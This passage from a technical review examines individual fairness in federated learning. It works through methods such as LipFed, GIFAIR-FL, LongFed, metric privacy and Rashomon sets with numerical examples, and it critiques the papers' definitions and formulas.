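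| | Distance moved at A | Distance moved at B | Rise in loss at A | Rise in loss at B | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget of 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.014 | 0.281 | 0.003 | 0.142 |
| Separate budgets of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A gets 99% of the shared budget, so training hardly tests the model on variations of B's patients. Separate budgets need a separate λ for each hospital, here 10 for A and 1 for B, and they move B's patients seven times as far as the shared budget does. The average rise in loss is smaller with separate budgets because any edits that stay within both of them also stay within the shared one.

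Small clients can have the opposite problem. If a hospital holds 1% of all records, the auditor could use the whole shared budget on that hospital and move each of its patients by a distance of 1. If the metric places very dissimilar people about 1 apart, the edited patients would no longer be comparable to the real ones.

Edits along directions that the metric ignores completely use none of the budget at any hospital, so neither problem affects them. How the clients divide the budget does matter for edits to relevant features, and for metrics that shrink sensitive differences without removing them.

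Researchers in robust optimisation have moved from one budget to several, though they use ordinary distances. *FDR-SVM* (2024) lets each client's data vary within its own radius, a limit on the Earthmover distance from the client's observed data. With only one client, this is the usual single budget, and with one record per client, it limits the edits to each person separately.

Bai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning*, compared separate radii with WAFL's single radius in a simulation with two clients. They adjusted the radii until the sets of possible distributions that the two methods train against were equally likely to contain the true distribution. WAFL then needed a larger radius and a larger set, so it trained against more cases that are unlikely in practice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated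 Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, add that a single radius is hard to choose, because it must be large enough to cover the plausible distributions without making the model too cautious.

Both of these newer methods also allow for uncertainty about how much each client will matter when the model is in use. Liu and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss then equals the largest value, over all possible client weights α, of

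Σ αk × (client *k*'s own worst-case loss).

A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the worst case over client weights is the loss of the worst-off client. If hospitals A and B start with the same ordinary loss, the worst case puts all the weight on A, and B drops out of the objective even though it has its own budget. This is useful for client fairness, but someone who wants individual fairness for B's patients should keep B's weight fixed.

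Liu and colleagues also calculated how much the worst-case loss can exceed the loss in actual use. If each client's true distribution lies within its radius, the difference is at most *L* × (2*r* + δ), where *L* limits how fast the loss changes, *r* is the largest radius and δ is the largest distance between two clients' true distributions. With *L* = 1, *r* = 0.02 and δ = 0.3, the difference is at most 0.34. Collecting more records allows a smaller *r* but leaves δ unchanged. Under a fair metric δ could be much smaller, since two hospitals whose patients differ only in race would be at distance 0. But the theorem assumes that different people are never at distance 0, so this would need a new proof.

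### Adding up what clients know about the metric

Every method so far in this setting assumes that the clients share a metric. They can learn one together with FACE, which finds the directions in which comparable people differ most. From the embeddings φ in its own comparable groups, each client computes a matrix of second moments:

*S*k = Σ (φ − group average)(φ − group average)ᵀ.

The server sums these matrices and removes the *m* directions with the most variation. This federated version is again a derivation. It gives exactly the same result as running FACE on the pooled data if every client uses the same embedding and no comparable group is split across clients.

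The three pairs of CVs in the earlier FACE example show how this works. With pairs, a client can use the differences directly. If one recruiter holds the pair with difference (2, 1) and another holds those with differences (4, 2) and (−0.5, 1), their matrices are

- first recruiter: [4, 2; 2, 1]
- second recruiter: [16.25, 7.5; 7.5, 5]
- sum: [20.25, 9.5; 9.5, 6].

The sum has a variation of 25 along (2, 1) and 1.25 perpendicular to it, as in the pooled calculation. But the first recruiter's matrix reveals the exact difference between its two CVs, except for the sign. Clients with few pairs would need extra protection, such as encryption that lets the server see only the sum.

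The server may fail to remove a sensitive direction when these directions differ among clients. Suppose comparable people at one client vary mostly along a direction related to gender, with a variation of 10, and those at another vary mostly along one related to race, with a variation of 8. If the server removes only one direction, it removes the one related to gender because that variation is larger. Differences related to race then count as relevant at both clients. A larger client also contributes more pairs, so its data can determine which direction the server removes.

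The server could remove every direction that any client considers sensitive. The resulting distance is never larger than any client's own, so a model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under this distance also satisfies it for every client. But if 20 clients each name five different directions, the server removes up to 100 directions from a 300-dimensional embedding, and some of them may be relevant for other clients. For example, a gap in employment may mainly reflect parental leave among one bank's customers and unstable income among another's.

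Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *FeDa4Fair* that clients' biases can conflict. They treated the 50 American states and Puerto Rico as clients and trained a separate model for each to predict income from 2018 census data. They measured demographic disparity, the largest difference between how often a group receives some prediction and how often everyone else does. The disparity was larger for sex than for race in 22 places, and larger for race in the other 29. In a version of the data with five racial categories, the group with the largest disparity was African-American in nine places, Asian in two, Alaska Native or American Indian in 16, and "Others" in 24.

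The researchers removed some records so that every client had a disparity above 0.09. For the comparison of sex and race, they increased whichever disparity was already larger, which probably exaggerated the conflict without creating it. The figures for racial groups are less reliable because rates in small groups vary a lot by chance, so the largest disparity will often fall on a small group.

In most states, the shared model trained with FedAvg had larger disparities for both sex and race than the state's local model. PUFFLE and Reweighing, two methods that reduce group disparities, lowered the disparity for sex in every state when set to target sex. But in most states the disparity for race was still higher than under the local model, though lower than with FedAvg. Only a few states, such as Alaska and Vermont, improved on both sex and race.

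Heilmann and colleagues showed that a federation can fix the most common fairness problem among its clients without fixing the main problem that some clients have. They measured only group fairness, so their results do not show that FACE would find different directions in different states.

### When a fair model stays accurate in a new population

A hospital that didn't help train the shared model may later use it on a different mix of patients. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues proved in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) that enforcing individual fairness can help a model stay accurate after such a change.

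Let *f* be the model and *f*₀ the true average outcome for people with given features. Let *R*(*f*) be the largest average squared change in *f* that an auditor can cause by moving people an average distance of at most ε, which is close to SenSeI's regulariser. For every population that such moves can produce, the theorem gives

average squared error in the new population ≤ 4 × [*R*(*f*) + *R*(*f*₀) + average squared error in the old one].

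The theorem holds because, when a move takes a person from *x* to *x′*, the error at *x′* is the sum of three parts: the change in the model's prediction, the error at *x*, and the change in the true average outcome. The square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares, so a factor of 3 would be enough. If *R*(*f*) and *R*(*f*₀) are both 0.001 and the old error is 0.01, the theorem limits the new error to 0.048.

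Both the model's unfairness and *R*(*f*₀) must be small. If a disease is more common in women than in men with otherwise identical records, the true risk changes with sex, and a model that ignores sex will make errors where the mix of men and women differs. The theorem also assumes that the same features lead to the same average outcome in both populations, which is false if, for example, two banks define default differently. Mukherjee and colleagues extend one of their related theorems to such cases in an appendix.

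The paper compares several methods on predicting occupations from biographies. The score takes the lower of the accuracies for men and women in each occupation, then averages over occupations. SenSR and SenSeI both reached 80.2%, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training. Counterfactual logit pairing reached 79.9% without searching for worst cases. Laplacian smoothing reached only 77.6%, although the paper has a theorem for it as well and describes the improvement from individual fairness methods as consistent. The score emphasizes the gender that a model handles worse in each occupation, but the biographies come from the same dataset, so the test gives little evidence of how the methods would perform at a new hospital with different equipment or record-keeping.

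Whether fairness carries over to a new hospital depends on the guarantee. A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all possible inputs satisfies it in any population. A guarantee that covers only most people in one population is weaker. Suppose 2% of the original patients have a comparable input with a substantially different score. If no type of patient is more than five times as common at the new hospital as at the original one, the share there is at most 10%. Without such a limit, the new hospital could treat mainly the patients for whom the model is unfair.

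Mukherjee and colleagues also did the reverse, using methods for adapting to new populations to make a model fair. These methods learn a representation that has the same distribution in two populations. If the populations are men and women, and sex shifts everyone's features by the same amount regardless of their relevant traits, then any such linear representation removes that shift. In their experiments, this made predictions less consistent than SenSeI did, but it only required dividing the data into two groups and didn't need a metric. A federation can't get the same benefit by aligning its hospitals' data, because that would remove whatever differs between the hospitals, which may be how sick the patients are rather than their race or sex.

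## Published federated methods and what they measure

In research on federated learning, the "individual" in "individual fairness" is often a client, or a subgroup within one client's data, rather than a person. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers published up to December 2024. In its list of definitions, individual fairness means that similar clients should get similar performance from the model.

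The gap between this and the 2012 definition depends partly on who the clients are. A phone usually has one user, who supplies the data and is affected by the predictions. A hospital supplies data about its patients and uses the model to make decisions about them. Taik and colleagues point out that "the client" may be an entire hospital, while the model affects patients, doctors and administrators.

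A model can perform equally well at two hospitals without making similar predictions for similar patients. Suppose it is right about 90 of 100 patients at each hospital. The ten errors at one hospital may all be for women whose records match those of men the model gets right. Conversely, a model that predicts "no complications" for everyone treats similar patients alike, but it is right for 95% of patients at a hospital where 5% have complications and only 70% at one where 30% do.

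### LipFed: equal losses for subgroups

*LipFed* (Selialia, Chandio and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Lipschitz condition but applies it to subgroups to prevent "fairness gerrymandering". In the paper's example, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair by either attribute alone, yet it rejects every Black woman.

In LipFed, a subgroup is the part of a group's data that one client holds. Black women at one client and white women at another would be two subgroups of the group "women". The method was meant to keep the gap between the model's performance on two such subgroups below the distance between them. Selialia and colleagues had no metric for that distance, so they replaced it with a fixed tolerance ε. Each round then works as follows:

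1. The server sends out the current model, along with a reference loss for each group, which it computed from the other clients' losses in the previous round.
2. Each client trains on its own data. It minimises (1 − λ) × its ordinary loss + λ × max(0, *G* − ε), where *G* adds up, over all groups, the gaps between the client's own loss on the group and the reference loss.
3. The client returns its new parameters and its loss on each group. It adds random noise to these losses to protect its data.
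4. The server averages the parameters and combines the noisy losses into new reference losses, using a weight for each client.

Using the same tolerance ε for all subgroups changes the meaning of the condition, because a metric would allow larger gaps between subgroups that differ more. The penalty also compares average losses, so it doesn't measure how differently the model treats any two people. Suppose the model gives every woman at one client a probability of 0.67 for the correct label. At another client, it gives half the women 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The average loss is 0.40 at both clients, so there is almost no gap for LipFed to penalise, whether or not the women given 0.9 resemble those given 0.5.

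The weights are also a problem. The paper's formula divides the number of records in a subgroup by the number in the whole federation, so a group's weights add up to its share of all the data. With ten equally common digits, that share is a tenth. If every client had a loss of 0.5 on the digit 7, the reference loss would be about 0.05, and each client would have a gap of 0.45 even though the model serves them all equally well. As written, the penalty would mostly lower the losses rather than equalize them.

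Dividing by the size of the group would fix this, but small subgroups would still have little influence on the reference loss. If a client holds 50 of a group's 1,000 records, its loss gets 5% of the weight. Selialia and colleagues say that this weighting stops larger subgroups from overshadowing smaller ones, but it has the opposite effect on the reference, although the small subgroup's own gap counts fully in its client's training. An appendix describes different weights, which favour subgroups whose images vary more from pixel to pixel, so it is unclear which weights produced the results.

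The experiments used six datasets: handwritten digits, garments, facial expressions, faces labelled by gender, and two sets of American census records for predicting income and employment. The image experiments had five or ten clients. The census experiments had about 50 according to the main text, but only ten according to an appendix. In the image datasets, the groups were the labels, such as a digit or an emotion, and the clients differed mainly in how much random noise the researchers had added to the pictures. A typical subgroup was something like very grainy pictures of the digit 7.

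Selialia and colleagues measured bias as the variation between clients in the share of a group's cases that the model recognised correctly. They report that LipFed reduced this variation by up to 49%, and by up to 25% when added to other federated methods. Accuracy stayed competitive, but the variation between groups sometimes increased. These results suggest that penalising gaps in loss can make a model perform more evenly across clients whose images differ in quality, such as hospitals with newer and older scanners, but they don't show that similar people get similar predictions.

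Selialia and colleagues claim too much about privacy. In their results, accuracy on the facial expression task fell from 51.07% without added noise to 48.43% at the strongest noise setting, yet they call the noise's effect on accuracy negligible and put it at 0.01%. Some of the drop may be chance, since accuracy on the gender task rose from 73.00% to 74.89% with the same noise. They are also wrong to argue that the Lipschitz constraint provides differential privacy by itself, because differential privacy needs randomness and a constraint on losses adds none.

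The paper's theorems limit how far the model's overall loss can be from the lowest possible loss, but they don't guarantee fairness either. They give one upper bound for subgroups and one for groups, which differ only in a term that measures how much the data varies. Both bounds come from an earlier analysis of FedAvg, and neither contains the fairness penalty, its weight λ or the tolerance. The constant *L* describes how smoothly the loss changes with the model's parameters, which is unrelated to how much predictions differ between similar people. The proofs also assume that the loss has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks.

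### GIFAIR-FL: even performance across clients

Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar (2021), in *GIFAIR-FL*, sort clients into groups, for example by region. One model is fairer than another if its performance varies less between the groups:

Var(*a*₁, …, *a*d) is smaller,

where *a*i is a measure such as the accuracy for group *i*. If every client forms its own group, Yue and colleagues call this individual fairness. It is the same as client fairness, and it contains no notion of similarity, since all clients should get equal performance however different their data is.

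They explain that the usual definitions of fairness assume some outcomes are good for the person concerned, such as getting a loan, and a device has no such outcome. A device can, however, have equal access to a model that works. This reasoning makes sense for a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but less sense for a group of banks, whose customers do have good and bad outcomes.

To even out performance, GIFAIR-FL minimises

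Σ *p*k *F*k + λ Σ |*L*i − *L*j|,

where *F*k is client *k*'s loss, *p*k is its share of the records, *L*i is the average loss in group *i*, and the second sum covers every pair of groups. Yue and colleagues proved that this amounts to changing the clients' weights in each round. A client gains weight for every group that is doing better than its own and loses weight for every group that is doing worse.

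Suppose three clients of equal size have losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each client is its own group, and λ is 0.1. The average loss is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.08, for a total of 0.48. Multiplying the three losses by 1.6, 1 and 0.4 before averaging them gives the same total. Training therefore gives the most weight to the client with the highest loss but doesn't ignore the others. Yue and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that consider only the worst-off client, which they call overly pessimistic.

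The penalty can also be too strong. In this example, the best-off client's multiplier is 1 − 6λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1/6. Training would then push the model toward worse performance for that client, because this also narrows the gap.

### Selecting similar clients equally often

A federated model tends to work better for the clients that the server often picks for training. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Full Participation*, therefore apply individual fairness to the selection. Their method, LongFed, requires for all clients *i* and *j* that

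if ‖∇*f*i − ∇*f*j‖² ≤ ε, then |*p*i − *p*j| ≤ δ.

The gradient ∇*f*i is the direction in which client *i*'s data would move the model, and *p*i is the share of rounds in which the server picks that client. With δ = 0.05, for example, the server is not allowed to pick one client in 12% of rounds and a very similar client in only 4%.

This has the same structure as Xu and Strohmer's softer condition, with clients in place of people and selection frequencies in place of predictions. Li and colleagues deliberately let clients with different data participate at very different rates, because selecting all clients equally often would use rounds on clients that add little to the model.

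The condition concerns averages over the whole of training, while the server has to choose clients round by round. LongFed solves this with running counters:

1. For each client *i*, the server finds the similar client *i*\* whose selection frequency so far differs most from *i*'s.
2. If the server picks *i* but not *i*\*, it raises *i*'s counter by 1 − δ. If it picks both or neither, it lowers the counter by δ, though never below 0. If it picks only *i*\*, it lowers the counter by 1 + δ.
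3. A high counter makes it costly to pick *i* again. Another counter tracks the opposite imbalance.
4. The server chooses clients one at a time, weighing the counters against a second goal: the chosen clients' gradients should add up to roughly what all the clients together would give.

Li and colleagues tested LongFed with 100 clients on two image datasets, picking five or ten per round. When each client had images of only one kind of garment, accuracy was about 20% higher than with most earlier selection methods. They also report that clients with similar data took part about equally often.

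The similarities may be badly out of date, however. After the first round, the server updates the distance between two clients only when it picks both in the same round. If it picked five of the 100 clients at random each round, it would update a given pair about once every 495 rounds. Most distances would then date from the start of training, when the model had learned nothing. Li and colleagues say that the old distances barely affect the model's convergence, but their claim concerns accuracy and doesn't establish that the right clients count as similar.

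### A measure for models that keep learning

Continual federated learning trains a shared model on new classes as they appear, and the model may forget old ones in the process. Noor (2024), in *Fairness in Continual Federated Learning*, argues that such a system should be fair in every round and not only at the end. The thesis takes this from Kant's ethics, which judges each act by itself, and contrasts it with the utilitarian habit of judging the final result. It states the Lipschitz condition for each time *t*:

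*d*(*f*t(*x*t), *f*t(*x′*t)) ≤ *L*t × *d*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *x* and *x′* are clients, and the outcome is the model's accuracy for each client. Two clients are similar if they have contributed to training in a similar way. Noor describes each client by six numbers, including how often and how regularly it took part, whether its participation was rising or falling, and how many classes it had encountered.

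In practice, the thesis replaces the inequality with a score for each pair of clients:

similarity × |change in accuracy for one − change in accuracy for the other|.

Suppose two clients have a similarity of 0.9, and a round of training raises one client's accuracy by 6 percentage points and the other's by 2. Their score is the similarity times the difference between those gains, or 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. A pair counts as fair if its score is below a chosen threshold, and the final measure is the share of pairs that are fair. A second score replaces the change in accuracy with forgetting, which is the share of its initial accuracy on each class that a client has since lost, averaged over classes.

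Noor compared several ways of selecting clients over five tasks. None was fair throughout, though the Low Participation and Low Average strategies were more stable and even than the rest. An existing method for continual federated learning was fair when judged as a whole but not when judged round by round. *Quantifying Individual Fairness in Continual Federated Learning* (2025) presents a measure of the same type that also tracks clients' behaviour over time.

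The score uses changes in accuracy, so it doesn't measure existing gaps between clients. If the model is right 90% of the time for one client and 40% for another, and both figures rise by one percentage point, the pair's score is a perfect 0.

A deeper problem is that the server helps determine which clients count as similar. If it rarely picks a certain client, that client's participation record will differ from the others'. This lowers their similarity, so the measure allows a larger gap in accuracy. A better measure would base similarity on something the server doesn't control, such as the data or how often a client was available.

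### Metric privacy: similar messages from similar clients

Galli, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning*, use a condition that looks almost exactly like the 2012 definition, although they introduce it for privacy. Clients train several shared models, and each client works with the one that fits its data best. Before sending its parameters to the server, a client adds noise, so that for any two parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂ and any set *S* of possible messages,

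P(message in *S* | θ₁) ≤ *e*^(ε*d*(θ₁,θ₂)) × P(message in *S* | θ₂).

Metric privacy has the same form as the fairness condition under the relative ℓ∞ distance, with clients' parameters in place of people and messages in place of outcomes. Clients with similar models send messages that are hard to tell apart, while the server can still distinguish clients with very different models and group them accordingly.

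The post-processing argument applies here too. If the server uses only the message, for example to assign it to one of several fixed groups, similar clients have similar probabilities of each outcome. But each client chooses its own model using its own data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice or the model's predictions about people.

The guarantee is also weak for large models, because the exponent within a client's neighbourhood is the number of parameters divided by a noise setting. For an image classifier with 206,590 parameters and a setting of 10, the exponent is about 20,659, which permits practically any difference. Accuracy had already dropped from 83% to 69% at that setting. Galli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is not meaningful for this model. In their tests, however, the noise defeated one attack that reconstructs images from updates.

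The method did better on hospital charge data, with 2,062 healthcare providers as clients. With three shared models and a noise setting of 5, the median client's exponent was 5.5, which allows one message to be about 245 times as likely as another. The worst-placed client's exponent was 21.6, which allows a factor of about 2.4 billion.

Galli and colleagues name individual fairness as one of the two main notions of fairness but measure only group fairness. At every noise level they tried, personalised models had smaller gaps between a majority and a minority than a single model. The test strongly favoured personalisation because they gave the two groups different rules. In the image data, for instance, the correct answer for an even-numbered class was 1 for the 1,736 majority users and 0 for the 382 minority users, whose images were rotated.

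Personalisation can make individual fairness across clients harder to achieve, because it lets the clients' models give different predictions for the same input. Galli and colleagues suggest reading the labels in their artificial data as approved and refused loans. Two applicants with the same features could then get different decisions because their groups have different models.

### No comparison of two people

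Neither the definitions that Taik and colleagues list nor the methods above require similar predictions for similar people at different clients. The federated version of SenSR in the previous section would at least train on comparable inputs, but it is a derivation that has not been tested in experiments.

| Method | What it compares | When two of them are similar | What must then be close |
|---|---|---|---|
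| 2012 definition | People | The fair metric gives a small distance | Their predictions |
| LipFed | Subgroups at different clients | They belong to the same group | Average losses |
| GIFAIR-FL | Clients | Similarity plays no role | Performance |
| LongFed | Clients | Their gradients are close | How often the server picks them |
| Continual-learning measure | Clients | They took part in training in similar ways | Changes in accuracy, or forgetting |
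| Metric privacy | Clients | Their parameters are close | The distribution of their messages |

Taik and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to researchers' habit of defining fairness by the system's architecture of a server and clients. Researchers therefore aim for balance between clients, often without saying whom this protects. Some measures that protect the system can harm people. For example, a defence against malicious participants may flag a client with unusual data as an attacker and exclude the minority that client serves.

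The usual experiments don't expose such harms. Fewer than 10% of the papers in the review tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for. Most split a standard dataset into artificial clients. Many papers on uniform performance across clients cite hospitals as motivation but test on pictures of digits or animals, with rotated images or missing classes standing in for real differences between clients. LipFed's noisy digits and the rotated characters of Galli and colleagues are typical. Such tests are easy to repeat, but a digit has no sensitive attribute, and nobody can say which two digits deserve the same treatment.

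### Equally good models that disagree about a person

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) examines predictions for individuals, but it compares models instead of people. It studies Rashomon sets, which are collections of models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions in some cases. If the models in a set disagree about an applicant, the decision depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start training. Heilmann and colleagues argue that people should know when this is so, because it gives them grounds to contest a decision.

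In a federation, two models can be equally good overall but not for every client. Suppose they may differ in accuracy by at most 0.002. The actual difference is 0.001 at a client with 1,000 records, 0.001 at one with 500, and 0.003 at another with 500. Heilmann and colleagues offer three definitions:

- **Global:** the weighted average of the differences must be within the limit. Here it is 0.0015, so the models belong to the same set.
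- ***t*-agreement:** at least a share *t* of the clients must be within the limit. Here two of three are, so the models belong together if *t* is at most 2/3.
- **Individual:** each client keeps its own set. The models belong together for the first two clients but not for the third.

"Individual" again refers to clients, but the measures applied to these sets of models concern people. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set makes a different decision from a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if one other model in the set replaced the baseline.

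Each client can calculate ambiguity on its own records and report one number, and the weighted average of these numbers is exactly the ambiguity for the whole federation. For discrepancy, the paper's formula takes the largest change at each client, weights it by the client's share of the records, and keeps only the highest result. With 20 clients of equal size and a model that changes 10% of decisions at each client, the true discrepancy is 10%, but the formula gives 0.5%. To get the exact figure, the server would have to add up the clients' counts of changed decisions for each model before taking the maximum.

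This error probably explains why Heilmann and colleagues found much higher discrepancy on two census tasks when they evaluated the models on a central test set than when they used the federated formula. They trained 400 models for each configuration, using Dutch census records, American income data and handwritten digits, mostly with 20 clients. They suggest that the federated definitions make predictions less volatile, but a formula that counts only one client would produce the same pattern.

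The other results don't depend on this formula. Requiring more clients to agree left fewer models in the set and usually reduced the conflict between them. On the income data, no models qualified when 90% of the clients had to be within the limit, even with a limit of 0.04. Individual clients often had values outside the federation's range, and their models generally disagreed more. A federation-wide average can therefore hide how arbitrary decisions are at one hospital or bank.

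Heilmann and colleagues propose letting each client choose the model that suits it from a set with nearly the same overall accuracy. They took 50 such models and measured the difference in predictions between men and women at each client. This gap varied widely, so a client could often pick a model with a smaller gap and lose little accuracy. At one client in the Dutch data, however, the model with the smallest gap was also the least accurate.

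This freedom has the same drawback as personalisation. If one hospital chooses the model with the smallest gap between men and women and another chooses the most accurate one, the same patient may get different decisions at the two hospitals. If every hospital picks from the same set, ambiguity limits how often this can happen, because a patient's decision can depend on the choice of model only if some model in the set disagrees with the baseline about that patient. An ambiguity of 5% therefore means the choice of model can affect at most 5% of patients, and the hospitals can establish this without exchanging records. But ambiguity compares each patient only with themselves, so it can be zero even if every model in the set treats two similar patients differently.
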